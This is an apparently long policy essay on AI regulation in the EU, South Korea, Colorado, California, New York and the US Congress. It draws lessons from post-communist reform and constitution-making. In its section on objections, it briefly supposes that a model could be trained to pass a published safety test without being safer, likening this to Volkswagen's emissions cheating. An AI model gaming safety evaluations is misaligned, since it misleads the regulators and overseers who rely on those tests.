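In other changes, the Union seems to admit that the original act went too far. The act required every organization that sells or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. The Union concluded that this strict duty did not suit every organization, and now asks only that they take measures to support staff in learning. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the old wording could have classed harmless features as high-risk.

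The change most likely to have come from lobbying is the treatment of machinery. AI in machinery no longer falls directly under most of the act, which AI Law Wiki attributes to pressure from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The EU says it made the change because machinery makers faced two overlapping laws. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the rules for machinery, to apply by August 2028. If those requirements turn out weaker or late, the change will have favoured one industry. Otherwise, it will mostly have removed the overlap between the two laws.

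The progress of the standards will be more informative than anything in the text. If they appear in 2027 and the duties begin that December, the postponement probably served its stated purpose. A second postponement when the standards are ready would point to lobbying. If the standards bodies still cannot agree on how to measure qualities such as fairness in hiring, more time could not have solved the problem and the act required too much.

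It would also help to know who asked for each change. A request is more likely to reflect a real difficulty if it came from hospitals, small firms and national regulators as well as large software companies. This test is imperfect because a large company can want a delay for selfish reasons and still be right that the standards are missing.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start a set number of months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Under the final version, the duties wait until those dates even if the standards come early. This fits the stated problem less closely than the first proposal did, but fixed dates are easier to plan for, so the change does not show that anyone negotiated in bad faith.

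### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the ruling and opposition parties agreed on it, and brought it into force on January 22, 2026, as MLex reported in *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the American lawyer Andrew Eichen describes three sets of duties: transparency rules for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. He adds that the act gives little detail on how far these duties go.

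The government chose to enforce the law lightly at first. The Korean science ministry speaks of "minimum regulation" and will generally delay investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. The fines are also small. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports that a company could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. A Korean official told journalists that the law was not perfect but "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*.

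South Korea has been revising the act almost continuously. Legislators approved changes on December 30, 2025, three weeks before it took effect, according to BABL AI's *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry also planned a task force to keep reviewing the act and its guidelines from February 2026. More amendments took effect on July 21. They included priority for AI products in public agencies' purchasing reviews and help for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). These amendments do more to promote AI than to define what companies must do.

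In November 2026 a national strategy committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, which the act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, a lawyer at a conference in Seoul complained that it was still unclear who owed which duties. There was also no adequate procedure for deciding who was responsible when an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

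So the act was in force for almost ten months without settled basic terms, after nearly thirteen months of preparation by the count in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This is a weakness, but the country found it while companies faced almost no risk of a fine. The grace period works rather like a trial run for the whole law, though the ministry learns less from it than it could because it has mostly put off investigations too. It hears about difficulties from companies that ask for advice but learns nothing from those that ignore the law.

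### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act would have made developers and users of AI take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session they only postponed the date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

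Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. A task force convened by the governor had spent six months on a new framework, and a new bill was based largely on its work, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The bill reached the state senate on May 1, passed 34 to 1 there and 57 to 6 in the house, and was signed by Polis on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

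The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) points out that it drops the general duty of care, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's comparison, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, reports that it also drops the impact assessments and risk-management programs. Developers must still document their systems. If an automated system helps to turn someone down for a job or a loan, that person must get an explanation within 30 days, and can have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

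*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents the state's changes to its AI law as a refinement. That is a fair description of the rights to an explanation and a human review, which are specific enough for an ordinary person to use. But the state also dropped the duties meant to prevent discrimination before anyone makes a decision. Legislators had learned from lawsuits, negotiations and objections, but they had not seen the law in operation, so they could not know whether those duties worked.

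Colorado is also repeating the problem of late details, because the attorney general's rules for the new law are not due until the day it takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, or else that the duties should be phased in, with human review among the first. Three consumer and privacy groups, led by EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The court's order also covers the new law, and LawFuel reports that the order will last until two weeks after a ruling on a motion xAI can file only once the rules are final. The law could therefore take effect while the order still prevents anyone from enforcing it.

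Colorado's experience suggests that the difficulty of repealing a law, which mattered so much in the pilot example, can be small before the law takes effect. Few companies had built departments around the 2024 act, and only seven legislators voted against replacing it. Hardly anyone has had to live with a postponed law, so it is easy to change, but people also learn little from it.

### One technology, one regulator or a few developers

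China has regulated AI one technology at a time. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those for "deep synthesis" such as face-swapping in January 2023, and interim measures for generative AI in August 2023. The 2022 rules required certain companies to file information about their algorithms in a government registry, and the later rules used the same registry.

Regulators also adjusted quickly. Their April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final version three months later, they asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

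This resembles the way China freed its economy and has some of the same advantages. But Chinese regulators can revise rules this easily partly because they face no independent legislature or courts, and much of what they enforce is political censorship. It would be safer for a democracy to copy the registry than to give its regulators as much discretion.

The British government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators to oversee AI. It gave them five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left each regulator to apply them in its own field. A medicines regulator already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic device is safe, so this approach needs less new state capacity than creating an agency would. But it works badly for general-purpose models, because their developers may not fall within any regulator's field. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised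 binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

California passed its frontier AI law on the second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to submit to audits. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

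New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act applies from January 2027. Companies have less work to do when one state adapts another's law, and New York could at least copy a statute from a similar legal system.

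These narrower laws have had a quieter start than the broad ones, which is some evidence for starting small, but they also ask for much less. A legislature can require a company to publish its own safety plan without knowing what a good plan contains. This helps at first but later becomes a weakness. California may or may not build on its narrow law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state enacted another AI law, SB 813, in 2026. As first proposed, that bill would have had state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices.

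### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments that increased with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

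By early December there were three main proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

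| | Who would test models | What release would depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Federal approval of each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting federal safety standards, with power for the Commerce Secretary to block release |

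The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The act's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

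Its timetable would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing. Yet the EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the main high-risk duties, and the standards still were not ready. Eighteen months may therefore be too short for institutions to prepare, even if it is also too long to keep up with the technology. Putting the emergency power first is a reasonable answer, provided the government receives incident reports and test results early enough to know when to use it.

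The MONITOR Act depends even more on having good tests early, because every release would need approval. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch can act much faster than Congress, but a later president can drop its measures just as fast, as happened to Biden's order.

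A weaker federal law might be easier to pass. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger rules. That is a real danger, because Congress may think it has dealt with AI and not return to it for years. But California's experience shows that a legislature can return to the subject after passing a modest law, and a stronger bill offers no protection unless it passes. None of the three proposals is law. When a new Congress convenes in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed.

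### Measuring what the laws do

So far, AI laws have produced much more evidence about how legislators pass and postpone rules than about whether the rules prevent harm. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, nor has New York's law, and Colorado's original act never will. South Korea has mostly put off enforcing its AI law. The EU's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and California's law are in effect, but only recently became so.

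Researchers can count published safety frameworks and incident reports, but these counts are poor measures of safety. If developers report 10 serious incidents in a law's first year and 30 in its second, AI may have become more dangerous, companies may have become more honest, or people may have used AI three times as much.

Comparing countries will not solve this, because AI companies sell the same models almost everywhere. If a developer improves its testing to comply with California law, users in Britain benefit too. A study that found no difference between California and Britain could then conclude that the law had failed, when it had worked in both places. This problem was milder in the post-communist studies, because a Polish price reform did little to change prices in Romania.

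The EU's exemption may offer a better comparison. Applicant-ranking systems launched shortly before December 2, 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties, but similar systems launched shortly afterwards will not. Researchers could compare the two groups' error rates and complaints from applicants, much as Brown and colleagues compared firms before and after privatization. Companies with weaker systems may hurry to launch before the deadline, so researchers would need to test the systems at launch as well as later. They would also need employers to agree to share records, ideally before the deadline.

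## Making rules that can be revised

Learning that an AI law works badly is useful only if someone can then change it. The people who wrote constitutions after communism faced a harder version of this problem, because constitutions are meant to be difficult to change. They had to write them while almost everything the constitutions would govern was changing, and scholars disagreed about how permanent the new texts should be.

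### A full constitution or a stopgap

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, wanted the new democracies to write full constitutions immediately. In *The Future of Liberal Revolution* (Ackerman 1992), he argued that most citizens think hard about the basic principles of politics only for short periods and then return to their private lives. Leaders should use such a period to build lasting foundations "before the opportunity for self-conscious transformation is lost". Afterwards, politicians would pass ordinary laws, and courts would strike down any that broke the founding principles. Changing those principles would take another mass movement.

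*The Dangers of Popular Constitution-Making* (Partlett, 2012) recounts that Ackerman warned against patching the old communist constitutions through parliamentary amendments. He preferred a special convention followed by a referendum. The political scientist Jon Elster worried that investors would hesitate to commit money for long if they expected the constitution to keep changing.

Holmes and Sunstein (1995), in *The Politics of Constitutional Revision in Eastern Europe*, recommended almost the opposite. They wanted parliaments to be able to amend constitutions fairly easily, usually without a referendum, with only a small core of basic rights and institutions beyond amendment. They reasoned that the drafters knew little about the future and often served their own interests, so their successors would have mistakes to correct. A government that could not change an unworkable rule might also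 ignore it, which would harm the rule of law more than an amendment would. They called this approach "stop-gap constitutionalism" and urged it "with some ambivalence". In calmer conditions they would have preferred a sharp line between constitutional and ordinary law.

Russia counts most heavily against Ackerman's advice. He had encouraged Yeltsin to refuse a deal with parliament and rally the public behind a new constitution. In 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament, and voters then approved a constitution that made the president very powerful. The presidents of Belarus and Kazakhstan also used referendums to get the constitutions they wanted. Partlett concludes that conventions and referendums helped such leaders get around parliaments that might have restrained them, while most Central European countries did better by leaving constitution-making to parliament. He accepts that other factors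 also contributed to these countries' success.

Roberts (2008), in *The politics of constitutional amendment in postcommunist Europe*, used evidence from 17 countries up to about 2005 to test whether the fear of easy amendment was justified. A typical country amended its constitution once every two and a half years. The amendments mostly weakened presidents, widened rights and made courts more independent. In the less democratic countries, ratings of the rule of law rose around the time of nine major amendments and fell around the time of two. Frye had found that presidents gained power in 9 of 23 administrations, but Roberts points out that all nine cases involved either a whole new constitution or an undemocratic country.

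This supports Holmes and Sunstein, but less strongly than it seems to. Roberts left out outright dictatorships, where leaders were most likely to abuse an amendment. Countries tended to make large changes just after becoming more democratic, so the same political shift may explain both the amendments and the better ratings. His data also end five years before the case that worries people most.

### Two provisional constitutions

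Poland and Hungary both began with stopgaps. In 1992 the Polish parliament passed an interim constitution, known as the Small Constitution, which set out how the president, the government and parliament would share power. The communist-era chapters on rights and courts stayed in force for the time being. President Lech Wałęsa exploited the interim text's ambiguities to claim more influence over ministers. The drafters of the full constitution of 1997 had five years of experience to work from, and they reduced the president's powers in response. Several right-wing parties had no seats in the parliament that adopted the constitution, and only about 53 percent of voters approved it, but nobody had amended it by 2005.

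In 1989, Hungary's communists and opposition negotiated a rewrite of the country's 1949 constitution. The new preamble described the text as valid until the country adopted a new constitution but set no date, and the text lasted 22 years. According to an essay in The American Interest, nothing ever forced Hungarian politicians to cooperate on a replacement, whereas the Czechs had to write a constitution when Czechoslovakia split.

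Two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution. In the 1990s legislators added a safeguard requiring four-fifths of them to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one, but two-thirds could repeal that safeguard. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 68 percent of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, and they repealed it. In 2011 they passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without any opposition votes. It discarded two decades of case law from a constitutional court that had been one of the strongest in the world.

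A two-thirds rule protects the opposition only if no single party can win two-thirds of the seats alone. The drafters of 1989 probably did not expect any party to do so, but the electoral system gave the winner many extra seats.

The Czech constitution has proved more durable, even though Roberts ranks it among the three easiest to amend in his sample. What The American Interest calls its "superrigid" parts protect the essentials of a democratic state, and parliament can change most of the rest with a three-fifths majority in each chamber. This is close to what Holmes and Sunstein recommended. Electing only a third of the senate at a time also helps, because a party cannot win control of both chambers in one landslide. But no Czech party has had a majority like Orbán's, so nobody knows how well the constitution would have withstood one.

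Poland after 2015 shows the limits of a constitution that is hard to amend. The Law and Justice party never had the votes to amend it, but took control of the constitutional court through ordinary laws and disputed appointments. Koncewicz, in *Unconstitutional capture and constitutional recapture*, treats this as one case of a wider pattern of "constitutional capture". A new government took office in December 2023, but it has struggled to repair the courts because presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto its bills.

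Hungary's new government has had the opposite experience. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that Fidesz won almost the same shares in 2022, and that Magyar is now using Fidesz's own methods against it. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July it passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Fidesz boycotted the vote. The amendment allows the removal of a president who refuses to sign constitutional amendments and requires constitutional judges to retire at 70.

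The government had given the public five days to comment on the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that Magyar has a mandate to repair the damage but objects to the haste and the lack of due process. It compares the new retirement age with a 2011 Fidesz measure that forced out senior judges. In 2013 Fidesz removed the age limit for constitutional judges to keep five it preferred in office. Tisza has now restored an age limit, which ends the term of the court's president.

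Magyar promises to prepare the next constitution more carefully. In December the government published a bill for a 40-member body that would include the opposition, universities and civic groups. The public can comment until January 15, according to ma.hu's *Alkotmányozás* (2026). But *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that the body would have no power to decide anything and that the government would write the final text. If Tisza then passes that text alone, the next party to win two-thirds will have the same excuse to write another constitution.

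### The European Union as an anchor

Outside pressure may explain much of the good record that Roberts found. Countries that wanted to join the European Union changed their constitutions to satisfy it. Several let foreigners buy land, although voters disliked the idea, and many strengthened their courts. Roberts counts eleven amendments directly connected to joining international organizations.

The Union lost most of this leverage once a country joined. It could no longer refuse membership, and it could suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agreed that the member was seriously violating the Union's values. Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary's 2011 retirement age for judges was unlawful, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies. The Union later withheld billions of euros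 from both countries, which gave it some leverage again.

Most new members did not backslide, so joining cannot have been the cause. But outside pressure had sometimes produced institutions with little support at home. Shielding an institution from politics also protects the people running it at the time. In the 1990s Hungary followed international advice and gave its judges an independent council, which the Czechs never did. The American Interest argues that this reform kept the communist-era judicial hierarchy in place and so made the courts a target.

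AI rules may need outside anchors too, such as an agreement that gives a country access to advanced chips in return for adopting safety rules. The European Union's experience suggests making that access renewable, because a government has less reason to keep its commitments once it has received everything it was offered.

### Six tools for revising AI rules

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of any new technology plan from the start to update their rules as evidence comes in. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make a similar case in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They recall that authorities worried that passengers on early steam trains would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. They call it a fallacy that governments have only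 one chance to regulate AI, but admit that rules tend to persist when the evidence changes because agreement was so hard to reach. Intending to revise a law is therefore not enough, and legislators have several ways to build revision into the text.

Legislators can pass a framework law, which sets out the main duties and lets an agency write the technical rules. The EU's AI Act works partly like this. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for the most capable models without a new act. But the technical rules may be late, as the EU's standards for high-risk systems were. A hostile minister can also make the law ineffective by approving weak rules, which attracts much less attention than repealing it.

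A scheduled review obliges someone to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but it may produce only a report if no one can compel action. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but the definitions won't change unless legislators act on the advice. American air quality law has a stronger version. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common pollutants every five years, and when it misses the deadline, as it often does, outside groups can sue and a judge can set a new deadline.

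A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. The legal scholar Ozan Varol has proposed the same device for constitutions. Albert (2013), in *Interview with Ozan Varol*, quotes his definition of a temporary constitution as one that lapses on a set date unless the country re-enacts it. Hungary's 1989 constitutional text had no expiry date. A sunset clause makes it easy to get rid of a bad law, but also to lose a good one. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause is safer on a concession to companies, such as Colorado's temporary grace period for fixing violations.

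Legislators can also write a threshold that adjusts automatically. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 100 units of computation when the largest model uses 200. If the largest grows fourfold each year, it will use 3,200 units two years later, and the fixed threshold will cover many models far behind the frontier. A threshold set at half the largest model would have risen to 1,600. The higher threshold keeps the agency's workload manageable, but it also exempts a model trained with 150 units that the law originally covered, even though that model is no safer than before. An adjusting threshold therefore suits duties meant only for the leading companies, but is a poor fit for dangers that depend on what a model can do.

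For those dangers, a law can tie duties to measured capabilities. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes passing such laws now and letting them take effect as AI develops. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already made similar "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help. Skladany objects that these pledges don't bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let companies decide what is sufficient. A law could fix these problems and still fail if capabilities are measured poorly. Testers may miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools, and a trigger based on a test score becomes useless once every cheap model passes the test. Legislators also have to think of each danger in advance. The first draft of the AI Act missed general-purpose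 models, and a trigger written at the same time would probably have missed them too.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under the regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU country to set one up or share one. A hospital might test a diagnostic system on a few hundred patients, with a doctor checking every result, while the regulator learns which errors are common. Like any voluntary pilot, a sandbox may attract mainly careful companies. Supervisors who have helped a product succeed may also struggle to judge it fairly afterwards. And a sandbox suits a single-purpose product much better than a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in ways nobody has tested.

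All six tools depend on people being able to learn from a mistake and recover. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats extreme risks separately for this reason, and recommends identifying them beforehand and planning for specific scenarios. A review after a catastrophe comes too late, so the power to stop a dangerous release has to be in the law from the start.

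### What to fix and what to leave open

The tools differ in how much of the law they leave open and in who can change it:

| Tool | What stays fixed | What can change | What brings the change about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework law | The agency, its powers and the main duties | Tests, limits and covered models | A decision by the agency |
| Scheduled review | The whole law until someone amends it | Whatever the review covers | A vote or an agency decision |
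| Sunset clause | Only the expiry date | The whole law, or the part that expires | Doing nothing |
| Adjusting threshold | The duties and the formula | Covered models | Growth in the largest models |
| Capability trigger | The duties and the trigger | Which duties apply to a model | A test result |
| Sandbox | The law for everyone outside | Rules for the participants | An agreement with the agency |

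An AI law should firmly establish an agency with secure funding, a legal right to developers' information, and the power to stop something dangerous, because the government needs these to learn and to act on what it learns. Legislators should leave tests, numerical limits and the list of covered models open to revision, since they depend on facts that will change. This approach applies Holmes and Sunstein's idea of a small protected core to an ordinary statute.

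A sunset clause should cover an agency's rules but not the agency itself. If the agency lapses along with its rules, its staff will leave and the next legislature will have no experience to draw on. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Keeping options open requires staff and information, so their argument does not support inaction.

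The Hungarian judicial council shows how protecting the core can go wrong. The law should protect the agency's powers and budget without making its first leaders hard to remove for poor work. Staggered terms would help by preventing any single government from choosing the whole board, much as no single election can replace the whole Czech senate.

In many countries an ordinary majority can repeal any of this, so "fixed" can only mean harder to change. A legislature can still make weakening the agency slow and visible, for example by putting the agency's powers in the statute and only its technical rules in an annex.

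### Objections to rules that keep changing

Companies say that they cannot plan around rules that may change. Elster raised the same worry about investors, and a developer deciding whether to spend billions on a new model has good reason to share it. Skladany replies that adaptive laws make life more predictable, since developers know in advance which duties will apply at each stage. That is true of a trigger or a formula, but much less true of an agency that can rewrite its tests at any time. Skladany also says that legislators could always change the adaptive rules, so their stability depends on politics. A fixed calendar would help. If the agency changes its tests once a year and gives six months' notice, a developer can plan for the change without knowing what it will be. Emergencies need an exception, which should expire quickly.

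Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rules, and few journalists or voters will follow the third revision of an annex. Suppose lobbyists have a 10 percent chance of gutting an important duty at each review, and nobody later restores it. The chance that the duty is gone after five reviews is 41 percent. Reviews could also strengthen the duty, so this risk doesn't rule out revision. But it favours holding fewer reviews, keeping the old rule in force unless the agency publishes evidence for changing it, and paying for consumer groups and independent researchers to take part.

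Another danger is that people learn to satisfy a procedure without doing what it was meant to ensure. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models this for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, officials set up standard checks that pass or flag each one. A later government that wants to abuse its power inherits the checks and can keep revising a decision until it passes. In the model, once the checks have deterred blatant violations, making them more standardized and easier to audit can increase the danger, because insiders can learn them more easily. Later governments may also find the system hard to dismantle. These are theoretical results, not findings about any actual government.

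The same thing can happen when a government regulates companies. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized the official laboratory test and cut emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to cheat because it was precise, public and the same for everyone. AI developers could similarly, perhaps even unintentionally, train a model to do well on a published safety test without making it any safer.

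Frequent changes to the tests make this harder, but they also make it harder for companies to plan. Schools have a workable compromise for exams, where pupils know the syllabus and the date but not the questions. An AI agency could likewise publish the dangers it tests for and the standard a model must meet, but keep the exact tests secret. A company whose model fails would have to be able to see the test afterwards and challenge the result. Otherwise, the agency could fail any company it disliked. After showing a company the test, the agency would need a new one for the next model, which is another reason to give it a secure budget.

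## How far the comparison holds

Any lesson for AI from the post-communist transitions in Poland or Russia depends on an analogy. People use historical analogies for several purposes, only some of which require the two cases to be alike.

### What an analogy has to share

*A Short Remark on Analogical Reasoning* (2019) distinguishes three parts of an analogy. The positive analogy is what holds in both cases, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the facts about the first case that may or may not hold in the second. Someone who argues by analogy infers that one of these neutral facts also holds in the second case.

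*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* discusses the work of the philosopher Paul Bartha, who examines the link between the shared facts and the inferred one. A long list of similarities does not make the inference sound. For example, someone might argue that an AI agency needs the right to inspect developers' records because Poland's securities commission could inspect brokers' books. In both cases, firms hold the information the regulator needs, and inspection makes violations easier to find. The link holds for AI, but it is weaker because a model is much harder to read than a balance sheet. Critics reasonably object that Bartha leaves words such as "relevant" and "critical" vague, so each link needs its own defence.

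*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often reject such lessons because a bomb is a narrow military technology and AI has uses everywhere. Hatz replies that many of these works don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for policies that failed, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to widen the range of policies discussed today. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, similarly separates conceptual analogies from predictive ones.

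The post-communist record can serve the same purposes. "Partial reform equilibrium" is a useful concept even if no AI company ever behaves like a Russian oil trader. But a warning is a prediction that a policy will fail again, so it requires the two cases to be more alike than Hatz's argument suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That failure is a warning about AI only if rivals would have similar suspicions today.

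Hatz also lists the limits of the method, including that nuclear history is a single case with no counterfactual. The transitions are better in this respect because there are more than twenty-five countries to compare, although governments did not choose their speed at random. Choosing the analogy is also a problem, because there are so many that anyone can find a precedent for a policy they already favour. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice influenced policy. The best protection against a biased choice is to state what the inference assumes and check the assumptions one at a time.

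### Nothing complete to copy

Reformers in 1990 could visit a working market economy, but no country has a mature system for overseeing AI. The United States, home to most leading developers, still relied largely on promises in autumn 2026. In late September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord included independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety, but the standards were voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

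The drafters of a comprehensive early code would have to invent most of it, which counts against writing one. This is less of a problem for individual duties, some of which already exist in other industries. Nuclear regulators make operators show in advance that certain risks stay below set limits, and one proposal that Hatz reviews would require the same of AI developers. Nuclear power and aviation also have established systems for reporting and investigating accidents. Legislators can copy these procedures but not the limits and tests, which engineers worked out for reactors over decades.

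The difference also matters less than it seems, because Russia's company law had expert foreign drafters and still failed for want of enforcement.

### Freeing prices is not like passing a law

The study's finding that fast reformers grew richer than slow ones could be used to argue for opposite AI policies. One reader might conclude that governments should regulate AI quickly. Another might note that the fast reformers mostly removed controls, and conclude that governments should quickly repeal whatever AI rules they have. Both would still need to explain why the correlation applies to AI.

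Freeing prices worked quickly because millions of buyers and sellers began setting prices themselves once officials stopped preventing them. But nobody does an audit just because a law permits it, so the success of free prices in Poland is no evidence that a government can build an inspectorate quickly. It is also poor evidence for leaving AI unregulated, because the price of bread mainly concerned the people buying and selling it, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who never used it.

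The part of the transition most like AI oversight is the slow building of securities commissions, courts and bankruptcy procedures. The evidence on these institutions is thinner than the evidence on growth, since much of it comes from two securities laws and a few surveys of managers, but it is more relevant to AI. It is mostly about enforcement and offers little guidance on how many months a parliament should take to pass a law.

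### Working courts and old laws

In much of the post-communist world, the old order had broken down, so reformers often could not move gradually. Most governments now considering AI laws have courts, consumer law and agencies that already supervise medicines, banks and aircraft, so they can go slowly and still leave people some protection. In this respect they are closer to China in 1978, whose state could enforce a plan while it experimented, than to Russia in 1992.

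But if legislators wait, existing law still governs AI, with some results that nobody intended. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) gives an example involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. When people asked American social media platforms to take deepfakes down, the platforms removed those reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because there were specific laws against copyright infringement. A woman in a fake sexual image therefore had a better remedy if she owned the original photograph.

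Nagar and Eaves see AI as a "critical juncture", a shock that magnifies small differences between institutions, so they want governments to prepare early. Their example is the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe. By their account, only Eastern lords used their power to cap wages, and serfdom grew stronger there while it weakened in the West. This contrast is overstated, since England's parliament also capped wages in 1351, though it could not enforce the cap. This helps connect the example with the Czech and Polish evidence, because the difference between East and West lay partly in who could enforce a rule.

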